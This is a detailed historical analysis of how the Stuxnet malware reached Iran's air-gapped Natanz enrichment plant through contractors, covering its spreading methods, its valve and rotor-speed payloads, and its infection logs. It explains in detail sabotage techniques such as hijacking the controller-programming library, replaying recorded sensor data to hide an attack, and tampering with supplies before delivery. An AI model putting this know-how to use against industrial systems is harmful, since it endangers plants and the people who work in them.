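# Contractors and maintenance as the way into isolated systems: Stuxnet, similar industrial cases, and AI installations

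## Why does a plant cut off from the internet still need outsiders?

Stuxnet is malware built to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, discovered it in June 2010. Kim Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* dates the damage to between 2007 and 2010. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010), so someone had to carry the malware in. The attribution to the United States and Israel rests on newspaper reporting. Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (New York Times, 2012) cited participants in a secret programme, code-named Olympic Games, that began under President Bush and that President Obama accelerated.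 Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) excerpts a Washington Post story from the same week, which also cited officials and named the same two countries. Neither government has openly admitted responsibility, and analysts could not tell from the code who was behind the attack.

In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that predates Stuxnet, previously the earliest known malware of its kind. Fast16 falsified the results of high-precision calculation software (The Hacker News, 2026) and, like Stuxnet, was probably meant to slow Iran's nuclear work (Fountain, 2026).

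### One routine job

An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks, which keeps out anyone trying to reach it by cable or radio. It still needs occasional changes, and these can come in through an ordinary repair job.

Suppose the staff of a plant want one of its valves to open at a slightly lower pressure. A programmable logic controller (controller for short) operates the valve. It is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and directly runs valves, motors and pumps, and it has no screen or keyboard. The people in the control room watch the operator display, which runs on a separate computer and shows the pressures, alarms and machine states that the controllers report. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013) points out that such display software does not itself move anything.

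An engineer changes the controller's program on an engineering workstation. When Langner wrote, this was an ordinary Windows computer running the controller vendor's software. It was often a laptop, because many controllers weren't on a network and an engineer had to plug in a cable on site to configure them. The engineer opens the project file for that part of the plant, lowers the pressure setting and saves the file. An engineer who works for a contractor, an outside firm that builds, programs or repairs equipment, may do this in an office with an internet connection, on a laptop that was at a different customer's site the week before.

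The change then has to get to the plant, either on the laptop itself or on removable media, meaning USB drives and other storage that people carry between computers. A guard checks the engineer's pass, and the engineer connects to the control cabinet and loads the new program. The engineer may also take a fresh copy of the project back for the firm's records. A file from an outside office now runs the valve, even though nobody has connected the plant to an outside network.

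### Natanz as a maintenance problem

Some plants need a maintenance visit from outside contractors once or twice a year. Natanz needed far more attention because its centrifuges were unreliable.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall of the rotor. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its gas to the next. At Natanz a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The centrifuges were IR-1s, based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Iran learned to manufacture the IR-1 in bulk but, according to Langner, never learned to run it reliably.

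Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, told Albright and colleagues that as many as ten percent of the centrifuges could fail each year. The inspectors' figures for early November 2009 show 36 cascades, with 5,904 centrifuges in total, either enriching uranium or under vacuum. Centrifuges usually spin in both states. At ten percent a year, about 590 of them would break, or eleven a week, even without an attack.

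Iran designed the plant to keep running when centrifuges failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-acting shut-off valves, which came to 492 valves in one cascade. When a machine began to shake, the control system closed its valves to cut it off from the piping, and maintenance engineers could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. But gas pressure rises when several machines in the same stage are cut off before anyone can replace them, so Iran added an exhaust valve to every stage, with a pressure sensor and a small dedicated controller to open it. Langner likens the hall at Natanz to an intensive care unit and contrasts it with a photograph of an installation by Urenco, the European company behind the original design, which had no such valves and hardly any instruments.

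The plant needed engineers for the equipment that made it possible to replace broken centrifuges. Its own mechanics could presumably do the replacing, which does not by itself change a controller's program. But sensors drift and need calibration, and settings need tuning. Engineers also have to update a control program when the layout it was written for changes. Arms Control Today's *Iran Prepares Improved Centrifuges* reports that Iran enlarged 12 of its 53 installed cascades from 164 machines to 174, which the former IAEA inspector Olli Heinonen thought would reduce the effect of failures. The software on the operator displays also changed. In 2011 Langner's team published a screenshot of one display on which they had drawn red lines to mark the borders between stages. In later Iranian footage the red lines were part of the program, so someone had rewritten the software and installed the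 new version at an air-gapped plant.

The size of Iran's centrifuge reserve is less clear. Langner writes that in the summer of 2010 Iran operated about 4,000 centrifuges and kept another 5,000 in stock. The IAEA counted roughly as many machines that were installed in the halls but not receiving uranium, so many of these "spares" were probably standing in idle or unfinished cascades. Iran certainly had replacements available. Warrick (2011) reported in the Washington Post that the IAEA's cameras at Natanz recorded workers hauling out crates of broken equipment over about six months from late 2009, and then the arrival of hundreds of new machines.

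Sabotage is easy to hide in a plant where machines break so often. The operator display showed each running centrifuge as a green dot and each isolated one as a grey dot, and grey dots were so ordinary that Iran let press photographers capture two of them during a presidential visit in 2008. A few more per week would have looked like a poor batch of rotors. Even the loss of about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, well above the usual rate, did not point clearly to an attack. When Albright and colleagues examined it half a year after Stuxnet's discovery, with the first analyses of the code available, they still had to consider faulty manufacture or assembly, and they called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation with open questions. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* gives an estimate of about 2,000 IR-1 machines broken since the plant started in 2007, so roughly half of the known losses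 fell outside that episode.

The attackers seem to have counted on this. One architect of the early attacks said the Iranians were expected to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence", a remark reprinted in D'Ascanio (2015), a law-of-war teaching case built on Sanger's article. Sanger (2012) said in *Obama's 'Secret Wars' Against America's Threats*, an interview about his book on the programme, that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. Unexplained faults are also a reason to call in more engineers, with more laptops, though no source documents this for Natanz.

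### What has to cross an air gap

Natanz was an extreme case of a common condition. Langner holds that practically every industrial or military site with industrial control systems depends on a network of contractors, many of them excellent at a narrow engineering task and poor at computer security. Over the life of a plant, all of the following have to pass through the gate:

- People: the plant's own staff, contractors' engineers, and now and then a specialist from the vendor for a fault that nobody on site can diagnose.
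- Laptops, with the vendor's programming software on them and often the projects of other customers.
- Program files, every time someone changes what a controller does.
- Updates to operating systems and vendors' software. An isolated computer cannot fetch these, so someone downloads them elsewhere and carries them in. A plant that skips them keeps running software with publicly known holes.
- Test instruments, such as the devices that technicians use to calibrate a pressure sensor. Many contain a computer of their own.
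- Spare parts, from a plain valve to a complete controller. Any part with a chip in it arrives with firmware, the low-level software stored in a device.

Some of this traffic also leaves the plant, which matters to spies as much as to saboteurs. According to the extracts in D'Ascanio, Olympic Games started with a piece of code called a beacon, which was meant to map how the computers at Natanz controlled the centrifuges. Such a map is useful only once it leaves the building.

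### Three ways to use the traffic

An attacker can exploit someone who is unaware of the attack, recruit someone to help knowingly, or alter a product before it reaches the plant.

An unwitting carrier is someone with legitimate access who brings malware in without knowing it. The attacker infects this person's computer or USB drive somewhere outside the plant, where security is weaker. In December 2010 Albright and colleagues suspected the personal computers of Natanz staff. Three years later Langner pointed to contractors, whose laptops and drives would sooner or later be connected to the plant's most critical systems without a guard objecting. Sanger's article includes the blunter remark that "there is always an idiot around who doesn't think much about the thumb drive", though "idiot" is unfair to an engineer who is doing what the job requires. The method is cheap and puts no agent at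 risk, but the attacker can't control when the malware arrives, or whether it does. To improve the odds, the malware has to copy itself from computer to computer, and every extra copy is another chance for someone to find it. Albright and colleagues thought this need to spread partly explained why Stuxnet turned up so far from its target.

A recruited insider also has legitimate access, but works for the attacker, with or without knowing the whole plan. The insider can take the malware to a particular machine on a particular day, so it does not need to spread by itself and can be much less conspicuous. However, the attacker has to recruit someone, put that person in danger, and depend on one individual who may change jobs or lose access. Langner observes that people in industrial security had discussed malicious insiders for years but had overlooked unwitting ones, whom he considers far more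 important. He is surely right in terms of numbers, since every engineer who visits a plant is a possible carrier and very few are possible agents. The numbers matter less for a single target of great value, because an intelligence service needs to find only one willing person.

Tampering before delivery needs no help, witting or unwitting, from anyone at the plant. The attacker alters equipment or software at the factory, at a dealer's or in transit, and the customer installs it. Iran had encountered this method before Stuxnet came to light. Albright and colleagues cite a New York Times report that a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey for its centrifuges. They take these to be frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, and add that the damage was limited. Iran was especially vulnerable because it bought much of its centrifuge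 equipment through smuggling networks and could hardly ask a manufacturer to vouch for a smuggled part. Siemens, the German maker of the controllers at Natanz, had stopped selling them to Iran. But Iran changed suppliers of frequency converters several times, and tampering with one dealer's goods gains an attacker nothing if the next order goes to another. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that hostile software had troubled some centrifuges and spoke of software "installed in electronic parts". Taken literally, that describes tampering before delivery, but the Stuxnet code that analysts recovered spreads through ordinary Windows computers and the USB drives that people carry between them.

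## How did Stuxnet get from an engineer's computer to the centrifuges?

The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, but they accepted new programs from any computer that ran the right Siemens software and was connected to them by cable. Stuxnet's developers therefore targeted these computers, called engineering workstations. They built two main versions of the malware, which differed in how they spread and how they attacked the centrifuges.

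### The workstation as a bridge

Engineers program Siemens controllers with a Windows package called Step 7. Step 7 communicates with a controller through a library, a file of ready-made routines that send blocks of program code to the controller and read them back. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), an analysis by the American security company Symantec, Stuxnet renamed this library and put its own version in the same place. The replacement offered the same 109 routines. It passed calls to 93 of them straight to the original library and intercepted calls to the other 16, including the routines for reading, writing and listing program blocks.

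From then on, when the workstation connected to a controller of the right type, Stuxnet added its own blocks to the controller's program. An engineer who read the program back saw a copy without those blocks. If the engineer loaded a fresh version, the false library inserted the blocks again during the transfer.

The controller accepted Stuxnet's code from the workstation because workstations normally supply its code, so Stuxnet did not have to break into it. Langner (2017) stresses in *Stuxnet und die Folgen*, the expanded German edition of his study, that this part of the attack relied on ordinary product features, most of which Siemens had still not changed. One connection was enough, since a controller keeps running its program after the engineer unplugs the cable. An infected controller could not pass the infection back to a workstation because it held only the payload, the part of the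 malware that does the harm, and not the part that spreads.

### The early version

The oldest version recovered so far is Stuxnet 0.5, named after the version number in its code. In November 2007 someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service, where neither the scanners nor the analysts who looked at it recognised it as malware. Symantec identified it only years later. In *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found that in November 2005 the attackers had registered the internet addresses of the control servers from which it could fetch updates. All four addresses showed the home page of the same invented advertising agency.

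Stuxnet 0.5 spread only inside Step 7 project files. When an engineer opened an infected project, Stuxnet started by exploiting a weakness in how Siemens's software loaded its libraries. It then infected other projects on the same disk and on any USB drive that someone plugged in. Engineers also spread it by e-mailing infected projects to colleagues. This version used no flaw in Windows and could not infect a computer without Step 7. Langner writes that an infected project looked legitimate or, at worst, pirated, because the only odd thing about it was that the copyright notice and licence terms were missing. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5* announcement, the company's sensors still found a small number of dormant copies in project files years after the version had stopped spreading.

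Langner considers it close to certain that the first copy entered Natanz on a USB stick, a portable workstation, or both. In the scenario he describes, the attackers infect a contractor's laptop away from the plant, either over the internet or by breaking into the contractor's office or a hotel room. This is an inference from how the code works, and it does not establish who carried the copy in or whether that person knew.

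The developers also designed Stuxnet to update without an internet connection. Computers inside the plant could not reach the developers' control servers, so infected machines on the same local network passed newer versions to one another. A single USB drive carrying a newer version could update them all.

### The versions of 2009 and 2010

Stuxnet 0.5 was programmed to stop contacting its servers after 11 January 2009 and to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009. The next version dates from 22 June 2009, twelve days before the infections were due to stop, and two more followed in March and April 2010.

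| | Stuxnet 0.5 | June 2009 version | 2010 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of spreading | Project files | Project files, local networks, USB drives | Project files, local networks, USB drives |
| Flaws in Windows | None | Three | Five |
| Stolen code signatures | None reported | None | Yes |
| Working payload | Valves | Rotor speed | Rotor speed |

The newer versions no longer needed Step 7 on a computer to infect it. On a local network, they copied themselves through shared folders, a flaw in Windows printer sharing, and an older flaw that Microsoft had fixed but many users had presumably not patched. They could also get in through WinCC, Siemens's software for operator displays, because its database password was built into the program and was the same for every customer.

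The June 2009 version spread from USB drives through AutoRun, the Windows function that starts a program when someone plugs in a drive. The 2010 versions exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut icons, so viewing the drive's contents was enough to infect a computer. The copy on the drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, which limited the spread somewhat. Symantec counted four flaws that the 2010 versions used and Microsoft had not yet fixed, two for spreading and two for gaining higher privileges on a computer. One of them, the printer flaw, was less secret than people first thought, because the magazine *Hakin9* had published it in April 2009, apparently without anyone at Microsoft acting on it.

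Stuxnet installed drivers, programs that run deep inside Windows, to restart itself and hide its files. Newer versions of Windows may reject a driver without a code signature, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a program and that nobody has altered it since. The drivers of June 2009 had no signature. From January 2010, later than many summaries suggest, they carried a stolen but valid signature from Realtek, a chip maker. In July 2010 another security company found a Stuxnet driver signed as JMicron, a second chip maker. The two firms were close neighbours, and Symantec suspects that someone physically entered both premises to steal the signing keys. VeriSign, which administered the certificates behind the signatures, revoked both certificates in July 2010.

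Symantec reconstructed the route from Stuxnet's technical features and calls its account speculation. In that account, Stuxnet first spread across an organisation's office network and then crossed to an unconnected workstation on a USB drive. *How Stuxnet Spreads*, by Byres, Ginter and Langill, shows how it could get through the defences of even a model site that followed recommended security practice and reach the controllers. The extract of the paper on Electrical Engineering Portal adds that contractors and clients constantly exchange project files and could hardly stop, because the design work depends on them.

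### Why the attackers made it spread more widely

Langner infers from the new means of spreading that the attackers had lost their earlier access. If they could still infect the laptops of authorised staff directly, they had little reason to add conspicuous techniques that an antivirus company would sooner or later notice. He also offers two other explanations. The newer payload attacked the system that drives the rotors, and a different firm that the attackers could not reach may have installed and configured that system. Wider spreading might also lead the attackers to secret nuclear sites they did not know about.

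The personnel may also have changed. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 was partly built on one software platform and its successors mainly on another, which suggests different developers. Langner thinks that an organisation with a stock of undisclosed Windows flaws joined or took over the project, and he hints at the National Security Agency (NSA) by placing the project's new centre in Maryland. Such an organisation would probably have used those flaws even if the old route still worked.

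Two facts complicate the idea that the attackers had lost access. First, self-copying was not new in 2009, because Stuxnet 0.5 already copied itself from project to project. Later versions only added more ways to spread. Second, The Hacker News reports that Fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, combined its payload with a means of spreading so that computers across a whole facility would make the same errors. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* mentions evidence that the United States may have developed Fast16. If the same country was behind both programs, the narrow spread of Stuxnet 0.5 was probably a choice.

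The timing is a second complication for Langner's inference that the attackers had lost access. The copy from November 2007 already contained the 2009 expiry dates, so the attackers had planned long before to retire or replace it by that summer. Lost access may explain why the replacement was so much more aggressive, but it isn't needed to explain the timing. The inference remains plausible, but the code alone cannot confirm it.

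### The first payload: raising the pressure

Stuxnet 0.5 attacked the system that kept Natanz running when centrifuges failed. Its main controllers were large Siemens S7-417s. Each operated the valves and read the pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

Before acting, Stuxnet checked that it was in the right plant. It read the labels that engineers had given each valve and sensor in the Step 7 project and compared them with the numbering at Natanz, including the 15 stages of a cascade and the number of centrifuges in each stage. The attackers must have had a copy of the plant's control program to write this check. Stuxnet then scored how well each cascade matched and selected the best six out of a possible 18. It repeated the check whenever an engineer loaded a program.

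On the controller, the malicious code placed itself between the legitimate program and the equipment. For most of the time it passed signals through unchanged and waited. One condition for an attack was that a cascade had been running for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. The valves also had to be steady and the pressures normal. Then the attack ran as follows:

1. The code recorded the sensor readings once a second for 21 seconds.
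2. It played this recording to the legitimate program in a loop. The program went on working as if nothing had happened and sent the same normal readings to the operator displays, while its own commands no longer reached the valves.
3. It closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade. All the machines in the two stages at either end were among them, so gas could not leave. The 24 machines in stage 10, where gas enters, stayed open.
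4. Gas kept flowing in and the pressure rose, until it reached about five times the normal value near the entrance or until about two hours had passed.
5. The code opened most of another set of valves for about three minutes, blocked any further changes for about seven, and returned to waiting.

The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure, and the small controllers that open them had displays where a passing technician could have seen it rise. Langner thinks the attackers changed the calibration, the setting a pressure controller uses to convert a sensor's signal into a pressure reading, so that any pressure looked normal, though he admits some uncertainty. McDonald and colleagues interpreted the relevant valves as shutting off flow into and out of the stages, but Langner argued from footage of a Natanz control-room screen that the first 15 relieve overpressure.

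*Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) estimates the normal gas pressure at the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760). At room temperature, uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr. A fivefold increase in pressure would bring the gas close to that point or past it, and an uneven solid deposit on a rotor at full speed can make it wobble and crash. If the machines in stage 10 survived, an attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges in a cascade, or 18 percent. Some of the 110 isolated machines might also be damaged, because the gas trapped inside would heat up.

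Later versions still contained most of the valve code, and analysts at first disagreed about why. Symantec judged it unfinished and disabled. Langner (2011) found that implausible, partly because his laboratory tests showed Stuxnet looking for one of the valve code's data blocks on the controllers. The discovery of Stuxnet 0.5, which contained a complete version of this code, showed that the valve attack had come first. Langner accepted in his 2013 study that the later versions no longer ran this code.

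### The second payload: changing the speed

The 2009 and 2010 versions targeted a different controller, the smaller S7-315. A single S7-315 ran the 164 motors of one cascade by sending digital commands to frequency converters, which change the frequency of the motors' current. Stuxnet attacked only if it found at least 33 converters from Vacon in Finland, Fararo Paya in Tehran, or a mix of the two.

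Stuxnet then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm they were running in the expected range. Two hours later, it ordered the converters to raise the frequency to 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions per minute, for 15 minutes. Langner gives the normal speed as 63,000. About 27 days later, it ordered them to lower the frequency to 2 hertz, or 120 revolutions per minute, and then return it to normal, which took 50 minutes in all. The two attacks continued to alternate about every 27 days. Centrifuges that shared a monitoring computer received the orders almost simultaneously.

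The orders to speed up and slow down the centrifuges can both break their rotors. According to Albright and colleagues, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 metres per second at 1,410 hertz, and its aluminium tube can withstand at most 440 to 450 metres per second. Slowing down is dangerous because the rotor normally spins above several critical speeds at which it vibrates strongly, and it can break each time it passes through one of them.

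These figures are the speeds Stuxnet commanded, and the rotors may never have reached them. The fifteen minutes included the time needed to accelerate. Albright and colleagues thought that a rotor slowing down might lose less than 200 hertz before the attack ended. It would then still be turning at more than 80 percent of its normal speed and might not pass through some of the critical speeds.

Langner (2011), in *How to Hijack a Controller*, explained that only the valve attack used the 21-second loop of recorded data. Popular accounts often merge this with the speed attack and describe operators watching a recording while the rotors race and slow down. The speed attack suspended the legitimate program for up to 50 minutes. A display connected to the controller would have gone on showing the last speeds that the program had stored, and these looked right because rotor speed hardly changes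 in normal operation. Langner adds that the smaller controller could not have run the replay in that form.

According to Symantec, the false library on the Windows computer recorded earlier motor frequencies and supplied them to the WinCC monitoring software during the speed attack. Langner's study describes only stale values in the controller's memory. The two accounts conflict on how the deception worked, but both imply that a WinCC display would have shown normal speeds. Langner suggests that staff in the hall without ear protection might still have noticed, because 164 centrifuges sound different when they slow down and speed up again.

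### How much damage did it do?

The main evidence for the speed attack comes from IAEA inspections of module A26, a block of 18 cascades. Twelve were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. By the time of the agency's February 2010 report, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18, a total of 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. The timing fits a version of Stuxnet that appeared in June 2009. It also fits a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months" before November 2010, although he denied that it had harmed equipment.

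Other facts fit Stuxnet less well as the cause. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. Module A24, next in line for an attack of this kind, showed no obvious widespread damage. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used either make of frequency converter that Stuxnet checked for, and the IAEA did not know which ones were there. Still, the ordinary alternative, a bad batch of centrifuges, does not explain why the machines in A26 ran for so long before they failed together.

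Langner has long been cautious about the outcome. In 2011 he joked that the objects Iran carried out in front of the IAEA's cameras might be damaged centrifuges or "oversize soda cans". Two years later he pointed out that no outsider knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected, so the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The match between the code and the cascades leaves little doubt about the target. Stuxnet probably caused a good part of the losses in A26, but the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of machines replaced, and no one can say how many of them Stuxnet broke.

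The effect of the earlier valve attack is even harder to isolate. The Institute for Science and International Security found that in 2007, and again from late 2008, Iran fed more uranium into the plant than its output would explain. It suggested that some of the excess went into the dump tanks, which receive gas from cascades in trouble. Langner takes the extra gas in the dump system as a sign that the attack had some effect. But Iran's exhaust valves vented into the same system whenever ordinary breakdowns raised the pressure, so the gas would have collected there without sabotage. Early on, up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed, close to the 18 percent in the institute's calculation. The institute notes that incompetent operation could account for that too.

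Whether Stuxnet succeeded depends on what the attackers wanted. Langner thinks they wanted centrifuges to wear out early and engineers to doubt their own work. He estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back about two years, and thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have set it back no further, because Iran could mass-produce replacements and would have discovered the cause quickly. The valve attack is good evidence for his view. The code monitored the centrifuges, probably through their vibration sensors, and stopped the attack before it caused catastrophic damage, although letting it continue would have destroyed hundreds of machines.

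The speed attack supports Langner's view less. It left the cascade protection system working, which he counts as restraint, but it also commanded the rotors to spin at the speed at which they break apart. The institute concluded that the attackers changed methods to break more centrifuges than the valve attack could, and McDonald and colleagues suspected that Stuxnet 0.5 had not fully met its goals. The attackers probably planned on attrition in 2007, but by 2009 they seem to have accepted a greater risk of discovery to do more damage.

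## Which contractors were infected, and how do we know?

The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet first infected computers at five organisations in Iran, most of them contractors that install or program industrial control systems. Analysts worked this out from the infection log that Stuxnet kept inside its own file. With enough copies, they could trace the infections back to the first computers. Nobody has published a log that traces Stuxnet into Natanz.

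### The log inside every copy

Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it recorded the time and the computer's name, network address and Windows domain. A domain is a group of computers that an organisation manages together, and administrators often name it after the organisation. Stuxnet carried this list to the next computer and added an entry there, so every copy was a slightly different file. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet patient zero attack targets revealed* quotes Liam O Murchu of Symantec, who describes the result as an ordered list of the computers infected so far.

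Each copy records one path, so analysts have to compare copies to see where paths divide. Suppose one copy lists computers A, B, C and D, and another lists A, B, C and E. The two lists match as far as C, so C infected both D and E. The blog post *Symantec dossier updated v14* (2011) points out that this method reveals a branch only if someone recovers a copy from each side of it. Otherwise the infections look like a single line, even if every computer on that line infected many others.

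By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 different copies of Stuxnet. Logs in those copies recorded about 12,000 infections in 1,800 domains, all traced to ten initial infections at five organisations. Symantec identified the five only as Domains A to E. The Russian security company Kaspersky named them in November 2014, after analysing more than 2,000 copies it had collected over two years. Its post, Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), appeared together with a book by Kim Zetter. An excerpt from the book, *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, names four of the five. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Zetter interviewed Kaspersky's researchers.

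The logs cover only part of the outbreak. Symantec also monitored traffic between infected computers and the attackers' control servers, and by late September 2010 it had counted about 100,000 infected machines, some 60 percent of them in Iran. That count excludes every computer without an internet connection. Such a computer could appear in a log only if a copy of Stuxnet left it and that copy, or one descended from it, later reached an antivirus company.

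### The five organisations

| Organisation | Name in the logs | First infections | Line of business | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | ISIE | 23 June 2009, 26 April 2010 | Automation for steel and power plants | Inferred, with high confidence |
| Behpajooh | behpajooh | 28 June 2009, 23 March and 13 May 2010 | Industrial control systems | Firm |
| Neda Industrial Group | NEDA | 7 July 2009 | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | Firm |
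| Control-Gostar Jahed | CGJ | 7 or 19 July 2009 | Design and programming of control systems | Inferred from initials |
| Probably Kalaye Electric | KALASERVER (a computer) | 11 May 2010, three computers | Centrifuge development | Uncertain |

The first computer on the list was named KASPERSKY, perhaps after its antivirus program, and belonged to the domain ISIE. Kaspersky's researchers first thought of the Iranian Society of Industrial Engineers and also considered a Russian company. They eventually settled, "with a high degree of certainty", on Foolad Technic, a firm in Isfahan with over 300 employees. They do not explain how the letters ISIE lead to that firm, so readers must take the identification largely on trust.

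Behpajooh, also in Isfahan, was easy to identify because the domain contained the company's name. According to Zetter, the company wrote on its website that it had installed Siemens S7-400 controllers at a steel plant in Isfahan, along with Step 7 and WinCC, the Siemens programs that Stuxnet exploited. The website did not mention Natanz. In 2006 a Dubai newspaper named a "Bejpajooh Inc" in Isfahan as the recipient of smuggled bomb components. If this is the same company, it was involved in Iran's secret procurement, but that does not prove it worked at the enrichment plant.

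Neda Industrial Group, an automation company in Tehran, has the best-documented link to Natanz. In 2011 the European Union froze its assets because it had worked at Natanz for Kalaye Electric, which supplied the site's pilot enrichment plant. Neda later challenged the sanctions before the EU's General Court. *Neda Industrial Group v Council* (2020) notes that Neda did not dispute providing services to Kalaye Electric at Natanz in June 2006. Neither Kaspersky nor Zetter offers comparable proof for Foolad Technic, Behpajooh or Control-Gostar Jahed.

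However, Neda did that job three years before Stuxnet reached its network. Neda told the EU that it had since turned away all clients under United Nations sanctions, which from December 2006 would have included Kalaye Electric. If so, Neda may have had no business at Natanz in July 2009. But Neda was arguing for its own removal from the EU sanctions list, and the client lists that the court mentions as unchallenged begin in 2014, so they don't cover 2009. The court found that the EU had not properly checked whether the sanctions on Neda were still needed, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2020/1699* (2020) took Neda off the list.

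Independent evidence shows that something was wrong at Neda in July 2009. On 22 July, about two weeks after the date in the log, a control engineer at the company asked for help on a Siemens user forum, in a post that Zetter later found. He signed the post "Behrooz" and wrote that every PC at the company had the same fault in a Step 7 library file, the type of file that Stuxnet replaces. The fault appeared on a clean computer if he copied files to it with a USB drive, but not if he used a CD or DVD. He suspected a virus, but he and his colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. His description matched how Stuxnet spread, but nobody on the forum recognised it, and Stuxnet was discovered eleven months later.

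Kaspersky identified Control-Gostar Jahed from the initials CGJ after a long search using search engines and social networks. It is "practically confident" of the match, while Zetter says only that CGJ is believed to be this company. Control-Gostar Jahed designs, programs and commissions control systems, with about 30 full-time staff in Tehran and 50 more in its workshop. The infection date is also uncertain, as Symantec's table gives 19 July 2009, while Kaspersky and Zetter give 7 July, the day Neda was infected.

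The fifth organisation's identity is the least certain. Kaspersky found three computers there, named KALASERVER, ANTIVIRUSPC and NAMADSERVER, and proposed two candidates. One is Kala Naft, which the General Court describes in a separate case as the central purchasing body of Iran's national oil company. The other is Kalaye Electric, which belongs to Iran's atomic energy organisation and assembled and tested IR-1 centrifuges between 1997 and 2002. Kaspersky favours Kalaye Electric, largely because it would have been an ideal target.

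The name is weak evidence that the fifth organisation was Kalaye Electric. "Kalaye Electric" means "electric goods", so other firms could easily have "kala" in their names. The Neda judgment gives "Kala-Electric" as a form of the company's name, which supports the identification a little. But Kaspersky based the identification partly on what the attackers probably wanted, so nobody can use it to prove what they wanted. Kaspersky's press statement, *Stuxnet Patient Zero* (2014), left out this doubt and described the fifth organisation as a producer of centrifuges.

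If the victim was Kalaye Electric, the attackers had infected part of the nuclear programme itself, not an outside contractor. In either case, an infection in May 2010 came too late to have caused the centrifuge losses at Natanz in 2009.

### From Behpajooh to the rest of the world

A single chain accounts for most of the known infections. On 1 March 2010, the developers compiled its version of Stuxnet, turning the source code into a working program. On 23 March, it infected a computer at Behpajooh. The computer's network address changed on 29 March, which Kaspersky takes as an indirect sign that it was a laptop only occasionally connected to the company's network.

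On 24 April Stuxnet spread from Behpajooh's network to a domain named MSCCO. Kaspersky thinks the domain most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, whose works are near Isfahan. By July the same branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The published log entries list only computers and dates, so they don't show how Stuxnet got from Behpajooh to MSCCO. An engineer visiting a customer could have carried it.

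The March version accounts for about 8,300 infections, or 69 percent of those in Symantec's logs, and all of them go back to one computer at Behpajooh. But Stuxnet hardly spread when the attackers infected the same company in June 2009 and May 2010. The June 2009 version had fewer ways of spreading, but the May 2010 version was almost identical to the March one.

Kaspersky attributes the difference to the steel works, which has an enormous number of computers and links to dozens of other Iranian enterprises. Symantec suggested that the March infection might have started in a department with weaker security, or that the small share of copies recovered was unrepresentative. The May infection also had less time to spread unnoticed, since VirusBlokAda reported Stuxnet five weeks later. Any or all of these explanations could be true.

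### How did the attackers reach the contractors?

The developers compiled the 2009 version on 22 June at 16:31. According to its log, it infected the computer at Foolad Technic at 4:40 the next morning, about twelve hours later. Kaspersky argues that this almost completely rules out a USB drive, because nobody could have carried one from the developers to Isfahan so quickly. Kaspersky does not say what the attackers used instead. The attackers might have sent an e-mail attachment or already had remote access to the firm's network.

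Symantec warns that time zones and wrongly set clocks could distort all these times. A time-zone error would change the interval by hours, not days, so the interval would still be too short for a long journey with a USB drive. A badly wrong clock on either computer would make Kaspersky's argument worthless. Kaspersky also overlooks that someone already in Isfahan could have downloaded the new file, copied it to a drive and plugged it in. The short interval is good evidence that the file reached Iran over a network, but weaker evidence of how it then got onto the infected computer.

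The other first infections came between 6 and 28 days after compilation, which left plenty of time for a courier. At the "Kala" organisation, a USB drive is the more likely route. Symantec concluded that someone had plugged the same infected drive into three computers there, and Kaspersky considers e-mail practically ruled out. Two of the three infections were only 17 seconds apart, so either the person moved quickly between computers or the computers' clocks differed slightly. The attackers probably used different methods for different firms.

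In April 2010 the attackers reinfected a computer at Foolad Technic that they had infected ten months earlier. They infected Behpajooh with all three versions of Stuxnet. Neither company seems to have noticed the first infection, or at least neither closed the route the attackers had used.

### The missing step into Natanz

Langner argues that the attackers chose contractors as "soft targets", whose security was certainly weaker than Natanz's, and relied on them to carry Stuxnet into the plant.

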